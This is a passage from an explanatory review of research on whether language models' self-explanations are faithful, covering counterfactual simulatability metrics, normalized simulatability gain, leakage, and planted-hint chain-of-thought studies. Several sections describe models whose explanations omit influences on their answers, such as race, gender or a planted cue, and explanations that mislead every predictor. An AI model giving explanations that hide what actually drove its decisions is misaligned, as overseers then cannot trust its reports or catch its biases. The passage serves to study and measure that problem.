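$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

Chen and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. The simplest is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "to". Without those words, the pork belly question has "hard", "find", "pork", "belly" and "Casablanca", and the pizza question has "difficult", "find", "pepperoni", "pizza" and "Casablanca". They share two of eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.25 and the generality is 0.75. "Hard" and "difficult" count as different words, so rephrasing a question can raise this version of the generality score without widening what the explanation covers.

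The second score, generality, is necessary because an explanation can be precise by covering very little. One example in the readers' instructions is "Citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar. Thus, citrus can grow in Ulaanbaatar." It supports predictions about lemons and oranges but not, according to the instructions, about palm trees. A model would probably answer the citrus questions consistently, so precision would be high and only generality would be low, even though the explanation gives no reason for its conclusion. Among the explanations in the study, precision and generality were almost uncorrelated (correlation at most 0.05).

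### Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The experiments used two datasets. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts, like the one about the BLT. In the Stanford Human Preference data, the model reads a post with two replies and picks the more helpful one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten follow-up questions per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the preference data. Paid readers who had passed a qualifying test predicted the answers for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 predicted them for the preference data. Although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to write questions with predictable answers, only 59 percent of the StrategyQA questions were predictable.

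| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Human preference | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Random guessing would score 50. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on the preference data. Neither chains of thought nor post-hoc explanations had a consistent advantage, although Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to do better because the model writes them before it answers.

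People's explanations of their own answers scored 91.5 on StrategyQA, and GPT-4's scored 82.8 on the same questions. This suggests that 100 is not a realistic target. However, the comparison may be biased in people's favor, because they could remember their explanations and try to stay consistent with them, while GPT-4 answered each follow-up question without its earlier explanation.

To find out whether GPT-4 could stand in for human readers, the researchers measured agreement between GPT-4's and people's predictions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, pairs of people averaged 0.504, and GPT-4 averaged 0.486 with people. On the preference data, pairs of people averaged 0.265, and GPT-4 averaged 0.296 with people. GPT-4 also tended to agree with people more on questions where people agreed more with each other (a correlation of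 0.398 over 1,532 questions).

This is decent evidence for StrategyQA, where the main results didn't rely on GPT-4's predictions. The main results on the preference data did rely on them, but people agreed with one another so little there that matching them doesn't show much. When GPT-4 is also the target model, it may also predict its own choice correctly just because it prefers the same reply, regardless of the explanation. That could account for some of the 93.0 and 91.5 in the table.

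### The FORCED control

Chen and colleagues also checked that precision falls when explanations are bad. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer, a condition they call FORCED. Precision dropped from 83.4 to 38.2. A score below 50 makes sense because a reader who accepts an argument for a false answer will predict more false answers, while the model mostly gives true ones.

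The control shows that the test can detect gross failures. But a justification of a false answer usually contains a false claim or a bad inference, which a fact-checker might catch without rerunning the model. It is harder to detect an explanation that is factually true and supports the right answer, but doesn't describe how the model reached it. The control includes no explanations known to be of that kind.

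### Precision and plausibility

Precision had almost no relationship with how plausible people found an explanation. Each question had four explanations, one of each type from each model. The correlation between plausibility and precision across those four, averaged over all the questions, was 0.012 (0.021 using ranks instead of raw scores). Companies often train models on human approval, and Chen and colleagues warn that this rewards plausibility and may not make explanations more predictive. Their follow-up, *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024), trains models directly for precision, which it calls "consistency".

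Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship, but different raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.388 with each other, so they were measuring something. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much noise could matter:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). If plausibility has a reliability of $R_1 = 0.388$ and precision has no noise ($R_2 = 1$), the true correlation is $0.012/\sqrt{0.388}$, or about 0.02.

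Precision scores contain some noise because each is based on only about six usable follow-up questions. In their 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues claimed that noise in neither measure could explain the result, but in the published version they make this claim only for plausibility. Still, for noise to reduce a true correlation of even 0.3 to the observed 0.012, the reliability of precision would have to be about 0.004. The formula is only approximate here, because 0.012 is an average of many correlations over four points each, but noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

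The finding's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. The near-zero correlation covers only ordinary explanations of the same question by two fairly capable models. It leaves out FORCED explanations, which had low precision and most of which raters would presumably have found implausible. Including them would probably have produced a positive correlation. Raters also saw the correct answer and judged whether the explanation justified it, which is narrower than whether it convinced them, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer should have received a low rating. The result is good evidence that choosing the better-rated of two ordinary explanations won't help a reader predict the model's answers, but it isn't evidence that ratings fail to identify terrible explanations.

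### What a high score can hide

Precision is not compared with how well readers would predict without the explanation. In one example from the readers' instructions for the preference data, a model prefers a reply about adding blueberries to a pound cake because it gives specific instructions. The follow-up post asks how to print a design on a T-shirt. One reply describes the steps and the other suggests looking on YouTube. The correct prediction is that the model will choose the detailed reply, but most people would predict that without knowing anything about the pound cake.

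Easy cases like this might explain why average precision was higher on the preference data than on StrategyQA (89.0 against 79.8), although the models did worse on the preference task (66.7 percent correct against 75.9). Chen and colleagues suggest instead that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities. Mayne and colleagues subtract the baseline and call the result the simulatability gain.

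The baseline matters on StrategyQA too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. On three sets of follow-up questions written by language models, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Across all types of follow-up question, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 with explanations. Each set had only 100 questions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also had to guess every time, and their accuracy on those three sets was between 46 and 58 percent. The much higher scores in the original study may therefore be partly due to letting participants answer "cannot tell".

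Another weakness is that the follow-up questions come from the explanation, so they mostly test what it mentions. The poster for Chen and colleagues' paper describes a model that rejects a 28-year-old Asian American woman for a software job. The explanation might be that she has limited proficiency in Python and Java, or that she is a woman. Suppose the model gives only the first reason, but both affected its decision. The follow-up questions will probably vary the candidates' programming skills, and the reader may predict every answer correctly. Even if one question changes only the gender, a reader who finds nothing about gender in the explanation can answer "cannot tell", which removes the question from the score. Leaving out gender would therefore not lower the explanation's score. Mention tests can catch such an omission because the experimenter chooses the edits independently of the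 explanation.

Chen and colleagues tried a program called Polyjuice, which edits questions without using the explanation. Readers could predict the answers to 56 percent of its questions, almost as many as the 59 percent for questions written from the explanation. Polyjuice's questions were much less varied, scoring 0.34 against 0.66 on the Jaccard measure of generality. But the similar percentages suggest that an experimenter could include some edits made without the explanation and not waste many more of the readers' judgments. The researchers acknowledge that the scores depend on which questions the language models write, and recommend that users and developers decide which inputs they care about.

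### When the reader's knowledge replaces the explanation

The reader's own knowledge can also wrongly raise or lower the score. Mayne and colleagues criticize the example of the pea and the dollar bill, which comes from the prompt for writing follow-up questions. The original explanation gives the pea's weight as about 1 gram. A reader who knows that a dollar bill weighs about the same will expect the model to answer that the two would balance. If the target model uses a weight of 2 grams for the bill, it will answer that they wouldn't, even if it compares weights exactly as the explanation describes. This mismatch will count against the explanation's precision.

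Shared knowledge can also make an explanation look better than it is. In the Japan Trench example, the reader looks up the depth and correctly predicts "yes". But a model that reached its answer in some other way, without comparing any heights and depths, would also answer "yes". The elephant example is a better test because the explanation implies something that a well-informed reader would not otherwise predict. If the model relies on a weight of one pound, it should answer that an elephant cannot defeat a tiger. If it doesn't, it will probably answer that the elephant can. Precision weights both kinds of question equally, so an explanation that contributed very little can score highly if most of the questions are like the one about the trench.

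### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can predict a yes/no answer exactly, but not the wording of a summary. Chen and colleagues suggested that readers could try to pick out the model's real output from a set of decoys. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead splits the explanation into short pieces called atomic units, and annotators check for each one separately.

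One explanation in their prompts accompanies a news story about a woman whose kidney donation led to six transplants. It recommends covering the subject's key decision, the factors behind the event's success, and the major outcomes. To test such an explanation, a language model writes a new article and the target model summarizes it. Annotators first check that the article contains all three elements. If it does, they count how many appear in the summary. A summary that included the decision and the outcomes but not the factors would score two thirds. In general, if $E$ is the set of units and $M(x')$ is the output for the new input,

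$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{a \in E : a \in M(x')\}|}{|E|}$$

Medical advice requires two kinds of unit, patient details and suggestions. The new question must include every patient detail in the explanation, and precision is the proportion of the explanation's suggestions that appear in the new advice.

In the main experiment, students annotated explanations by GPT-4 Turbo, with 15 explanations of each type per task and three new inputs for each.

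| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger run, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, gave similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. Chains of thought did better than post-hoc explanations on summaries, the reverse of the students' result, so neither comparison is good evidence that one type of explanation is better.

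The method itself also worked less well on medical advice than on summaries. GPT-4 Turbo split 96 percent of the summary explanations correctly but 57 percent of the medical ones. Of the new inputs it wrote, 74 of 76 articles contained everything they needed to, compared with 52 of 90 medical questions. To check the scoring, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the target model the original explanation when it produced its new outputs. Precision was then 1.00, and they conclude that the low medical scores reflect the model's behavior and not the scoring.

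They suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A way of summarizing carries over from one article to the next, whereas medical advice depends on the details of the case. In their example, a model might advise someone who gets chest pain during exercise to reduce the intensity. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise them to stop taking it. The second question still contains every detail of the first, so it qualifies as a test of the first explanation, and the new advice counts as a failure even though the added detail justifies it. Because the rule requires only that the old details remain and allows important new ones, the test may give a model a low score for responding sensibly.

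The high scores for summaries are doubtful for a different reason. The prompt told the models to keep these explanations abstract and threatened heavy penalties for being too specific. Almost any competent news summary includes the key event and its main outcomes, so a model that gives this as its explanation will score well whether or not the explanation describes how the model works. The study didn't test how well predictors did without an explanation, which would help to settle this. Karvonen and colleagues made that comparison for other open-ended behavior. Predictors who saw explanations from two Qwen models, before any special training, did no better than predictors who saw only the conversation.

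## Experiments that compare predictions with and without the explanation

A predictor that knows the target model's original answer can often guess its answer to an edited question without an explanation, because many edits leave the answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues' precision score doesn't separate these guesses from what the explanation contributes, but a no-explanation baseline does. For the baseline, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the edited question. It then makes a second prediction with the explanation added, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain.

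### Explanations that give the answer away

Subtracting a baseline isn't enough if the predictor has to guess the same answer that the explanation justifies. An explanation that ends "so the answer is B" lets anyone guess "B", even if everything before it is false. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They call an explanation leaking if the predictor can name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. They didn't discard such explanations, because a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. Instead, they calculated the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and averaged the two:

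$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leak}} + G_{\text{no leak}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. The predictor's accuracy rises from 60 to 95 percent on those 80 and falls from 60 to 50 percent on the other 20. The ordinary gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is only 12.5 because it gives the two groups equal weight. A model therefore can't raise its score just by leaking more often. The correction is only partial, because the leaking group still has half the weight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids the problem by testing only explanations that point to parts of the input.

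Counterfactual edits remove the simplest kind of leak, because the predictor already knows the original answer and has to guess a new one. Other leaks are easy to miss. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied a protocol in which language models read about the concepts a text classifier uses and then predict its outputs on new texts. The protocol replaces class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" to keep the predictors from simply classifying the texts themselves. Poché and colleagues added a trivial explanation that linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method, although it revealed only what the label meant.

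### Normalized simulatability gain

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues ran the largest study with a no-explanation baseline, testing 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions with two possible answers, drawn from seven datasets. Six are tables in which each row describes a person, and the model predicts whether that person has heart disease, has diabetes, will have breast cancer again, will leave their job, earns more than $50,000 a year, or signed up for a bank deposit. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

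For the six tables, the researchers paired existing rows instead of writing edits. They grouped numbers such as age into ranges, then matched each row with another from the same table that differed in at most two features. They also required the rows near each original to have a mix of true outcomes. Using existing rows lets two features change together and avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' method of editing one concept at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The Moral Machines pairs keep the same types of character and change how many of each there are. The study had 7,000 pairs in total, 1,000 per dataset.

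Five language models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Their instructions were to follow the target model's reasoning even where they disagreed with it. Because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

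If predictors get 80 percent right without explanations and 86 percent with them, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. On net, the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The table lists some of these models, with accuracy averaged over the five predictors.

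| Target model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5 | 81.8 | 9.3 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
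| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

Larger models did not always score higher. NSG rose with each increase in size among the Qwen models, but the best Gemma model had 4 billion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the cheaper Sonnet. Longer reasoning made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly. Siegel and colleagues, who used inserted words and models from early 2025 or before, had found a steadier improvement with size.

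The subject of the questions mattered more. Average NSG was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions and 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on BBQ, the set of questions about social stereotypes, and again got low scores (9.4 percent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B).

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. To find out how many, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly on every edited question. A predictor that always named the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35 percent for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

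### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still make some predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. They list the rate of such explanations for ten models, and it ranges from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7 percent.

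One of these cases is the driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 stayed on course but swerved when the victims' genders were swapped. Its explanation for staying on course was partly that pedestrians deserve protection even when they cross illegally. That reason applies equally to both versions, so a predictor who accepts it will expect the same choice in both.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. When the woman was Black and divorced, with everything else the same, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation discussed the gender pay gap but didn't mention race or marital status. Because the edit changed both features at once, we can't tell which of them mattered, and other edits that change several features have the same drawback.

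On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the edit changed education or occupation. They were no more common when it changed race, sex or age than when it didn't, so they don't seem to reflect a general tendency to hide social bias. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

These rates call for caution because they include every case where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some errors also come from the target model's randomness. The method also can't score explanations in which the model admits uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option "arbitrarily" because it had to choose. Checking that claim would require running the same question many times, and the main experiment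 ran each question only once.

### Explanations from other models

An explanation might help predictors even if it is unrelated to the target model's own reasoning. For example, any sensible discussion of heart disease could remind a predictor which symptoms matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They excluded predictors from either model's family and used at most the three strongest target models from each family.

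| Target family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another family's (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In all five families, a model's own explanations led to better predictions of its answers than another model's explanations did, and every 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having less than two years at the company, while Sonnet put most weight on her low pay and junior position, given her age and degree. The edited version gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still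 predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's answer right when they had that model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

That example is unusually clear. On average, explanations from other model families kept between 88 and 95 percent of the gain. Because baseline accuracy was a little above 70 percent, the difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG is roughly half a point to just over one point of accuracy. Predictors could have learned most of what they did from the explanation of another model that gave the same answer.

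Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. Access to a written reasoning trace can't fully explain the difference, because the Gemma models don't produce one. GPT-5.2 also kept an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning turned off, although the interval was wide (4.5 to 13.2). In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention a less striking possibility, that models may have learned something about their own tendencies during training without being able to inspect a particular decision.

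The experiment leaves open whether outsiders could explain the target model as well as it explains itself. The replacement explanations came from models that were justifying their own answers, not trying to explain the target model, and that hadn't seen how it answered other questions. An outsider who had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers might well have noticed how much weight it gives to time in a job. Training-based tests of privileged access address this by training the outside model on the target's behavior. Mayne and colleagues' comparison does show that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them.

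### Human predictors and other kinds of edit

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors. Hong and Roth used both people and models in their January 2026 study, which found that explanations gave people little benefit on follow-up questions written by language models. They also tried four kinds of edit based on pragmatics, the study of how context and conversational expectations affect meaning. The table shows how often the human participants predicted correctly, with 100 questions of each kind.

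| Edit | Example | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an assumption | "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about a president, if France had no king | 36 | 40 |
| Replace a key term | Could a cheetah outrun a car, or a sports car? | 76 | 80 |
| Change a quantifier | Do all birds fly, or some? | 82 | 84 |
| Add context | Is this animal a good pet, given that it is a large wild tiger? | 76 | 82 |

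Across all seven sets of questions, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, an NSG of about 5 percent, well below the 11 to 37 percent in Mayne and colleagues' study. This is weak evidence of any benefit, though Hong and Roth describe it as a measurable gain. If the 700 predictions in each condition were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The explanations made participants much more confident and at most slightly more accurate.

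The participants' notes suggest why the benefit was small. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied directly to the new question. They didn't help when the edit changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some persuasive details also led people to make wrong predictions. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would also judge police work dangerous.

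Language models gained far more from the same kinds of explanation. Averaged over the sets of questions, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and about 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may be an artifact of the scoring. The predictors first judged whether they had enough information to infer an answer, and on questions with added context the weaker one scored 40.5 percent without explanations, which is below chance, probably because declining to guess counted as an error. If so, an explanation that merely made the predictor willing to guess would have raised its score.

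The models' guesses also matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, on questions with two possible answers. So when explanations improve a model's predictions, that is poor evidence that they would improve people's. This applies to Mayne and colleagues' results too, although people might find it easier to work through a table of patients than to guess what GPT-4 would answer about a hypothetical president of France.

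### Influential sentences and written reasoning

A predictor can also use explanations from attribution methods, which change parts of the input, measure how the output responds, and rank the parts by influence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a June 2026 paper by the same two researchers, turns such rankings into sentences and compares them with models' own explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that couldn't be answered from the passage. In each of 1,204 pairs, the "edit" replaced the original question with another about the same passage. GPT-5-mini then had to predict the exact wording of the target model's answer to the new question.

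The table shows the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, over the no-explanation baseline.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted in full | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

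The paper concludes that chains of thought are the most useful explanations and that whole sentences are better than single words. But the printed instructions give GPT-5-mini only the two questions and the original answer, plus the explanation in the second condition. They leave out the passage, which the paper's definition of the input includes. If GPT-5-mini really didn't see the passage, any explanation that quoted or described it would leak facts needed for the new question, even though the explanation was about a different answer.

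Several results fit this interpretation. For Llama, quoting a random sentence from the passage raised exact matches by 4.5 points, so some of the benefit came from passage text that was not chosen for its influence. Rewriting the quoted sentences removed most of the gain from quoting them. In one example, the full sentence mentions that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heat changes in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version keeps only the patent, which is enough to justify the original answer but less useful for other questions about the passage.

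The paper's example of a helpful chain of thought also concerns the passage. The new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890. The target model's earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with this GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. That fact is useful, but anyone who had read the passage would already have known it.

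Other models' chains of thought worked nearly as well, keeping 79 to 98 percent of the gain for a given target. Like Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations from other model families kept 88 to 95 percent, the paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

The results conflict on whether chains of thought are more useful than post-hoc explanations. Hong and Roth's January study found no clear difference between the two. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 3 models, the explanations in the final response were more useful than the reasoning traces, which were about five times as long. Predictors in that study saw every feature of each case, so a trace couldn't help by supplying missing facts. The missing passage in the June paper may account for much of the large advantage that chains of thought had there.

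A second experiment in the June paper did provide the passage. The researchers trained a small student model to imitate each target model's answers, either with or without its explanations, and tested the student on new questions without explanations. Training on quoted sentences changed the exact-match score by at most one point. Training on chains of thought raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. But training on worked reasoning may simply make a small model better at reading comprehension, so this isn't clear evidence that the student learned how the target model decides.

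### How the predictor changes the result

A predictor that is already accurate without the explanation has less room to improve with it. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors illustrate this, although the two with the highest baselines were tested on a smaller sample of pairs. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Predictor | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
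| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 |

Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without explanations as Gemma 3 27B did with them. A better predictor could apparently infer much of the information that the weaker predictors got from the explanations. Normalizing reduces the gap between predictors but doesn't remove it. Current models are considerably stronger than any of these five, so the same explanations might produce a smaller gain today. The ranking of target models was fairly stable across predictors, so comparisons between target models are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

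Explanations can also help by correcting a predictor's existing bias. When the target model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without explanations and 12 to 20 percent with them. A predictor that sees two nearly identical patients may assume that the difference must matter, and any confident defense of the original answer could weaken that assumption. Hong and Roth's predictors had the opposite bias. They tended to repeat the original answer, and explanations usually made them do so less, especially when that answer was wrong. So explanations don't simply push predictors toward the original answer, but the size of the gain still depends partly on which mistakes the predictor makes without them.

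A predictor may also make little use of the explanation. In Poché and colleagues' experiments with visible class names, language models predicted a classifier's outputs on a test set where half of those outputs were wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50 percent. Predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70 percent on several datasets, so they shared at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For one set of professions, a method whose leading concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Professor" and "Faculty" scored the same as one that produced "Dentistry" and "teeth". The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, harder tasks, and more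 cases where the target model is wrong.

### How the edits and the baseline change the result

Mayne and colleagues found that NSG for Qwen3-32B fell as they allowed the edited row to differ in more features. The type of task seems to matter even more. Qwen3-8B scored 29 percent in their study, but it was one of two Qwen models whose explanations didn't help weak or strong predictors in the open-ended tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain this. In the tabular questions, a model can explain how each of about ten features counts, and the edit always changes one or two of them. An ordinary conversation has no such list, so an explanation can easily omit whatever the experimenter changes.

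The choice of baseline also affects the score. Mayne and colleagues tried a baseline in which predictors saw neither the explanation nor the original answer. The smallest Qwen model then had the highest NSG of the six Qwen models, although it had the lowest in the main experiment. It gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so seeing one answer was enough to predict most of the others. Only the predictors with the explanation saw that answer, so the score counted the benefit of seeing it as a benefit of the explanation.

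NSG also becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. Losing one point of accuracy lowers NSG by about 0.03 at a baseline of 70 percent, but by 0.20 at 95 percent. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used NSG to evaluate models trained to follow their own stated rules. In one version, which changed only the model's behavior, the model refused 62 percent of the requests that its rules implied it should refuse, up from 36 percent, but its NSG fell from −0.09 to −0.29. Pres and colleagues attribute the low score to training that changed the model's responses without improving its descriptions of them. A higher baseline could also have contributed, because a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably is easier to predict without reading its rules. Reporting both accuracies alongside NSG would let readers distinguish between these explanations.

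### Whether a gain shows that an explanation is faithful

Mayne and colleagues treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. Hong and Roth more cautiously describe their gains as a measure of usefulness, noting that an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model decided.

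An explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. If a model's explanation were false but happened to describe how most models judge heart disease, it would still help predict a target that judges it in the usual way. Explanations borrowed from other model families show that this kind of help is common, since they explained a different model's decision and still provided most of the gain. The extra benefit from a model's own explanation is better evidence of faithfulness, because general knowledge of the task can't easily account for it, but that benefit is much smaller than the headline figures.

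Even that extra benefit is better evidence about the model's tendencies than about a single decision. Suppose GPT-5.2 usually gives great weight to time in a job and mentions this whenever it explains a prediction about an employee. Its explanations would help predictors on most edits, even for an employee whose low pay actually determined the prediction. The test would detect that error only if the edit changed her pay or her time in the job, and even then one failure among many successes would hardly lower the average.

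An explanation can also be accurate without improving predictions. The attribution method in the June paper picks out a word because changing it affects the model's answer, so naming that word is a reasonable claim about what influenced the model. But the word was almost useless for predicting answers to other questions. The explanation may be enough for someone who wants to know whether "Arthur" affected the answer about the steam engine, but a question about a different engineer doesn't test that.

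## Planted hints and edited reasoning in chain-of-thought studies

Someone reading a model's chain of thought usually can't tell whether it leaves out something that influenced the answer, because they don't know everything that influenced it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and checking whether the chain of thought describes how the cue changed the answer.

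### How the hint design works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the design to 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and the harder GPQA Diamond. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a cue pointing to it.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the cued option.
4. Give the reasoning to a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether it acknowledges the cue's influence. The admission rate is the share of kept cases in which it does.

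Without the first step, a wrong answer that matches the cue could be the model's own mistake. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) skipped this step and counted every choice of the cued option as a sign of influence.

Some switches also happen by chance. Suppose that after adding a cue, 12 percent of answers move to the cued option and 4 percent move to one of the other two options. If random switches are spread evenly, about 2 of the 12 points are random, and honest reasoning would not include the cue as a reason for those switches. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, corrects for this. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the cued answer by chance. It also keeps only questions that the model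 answers correctly without the cue.

### Admission rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the bias. The essay *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

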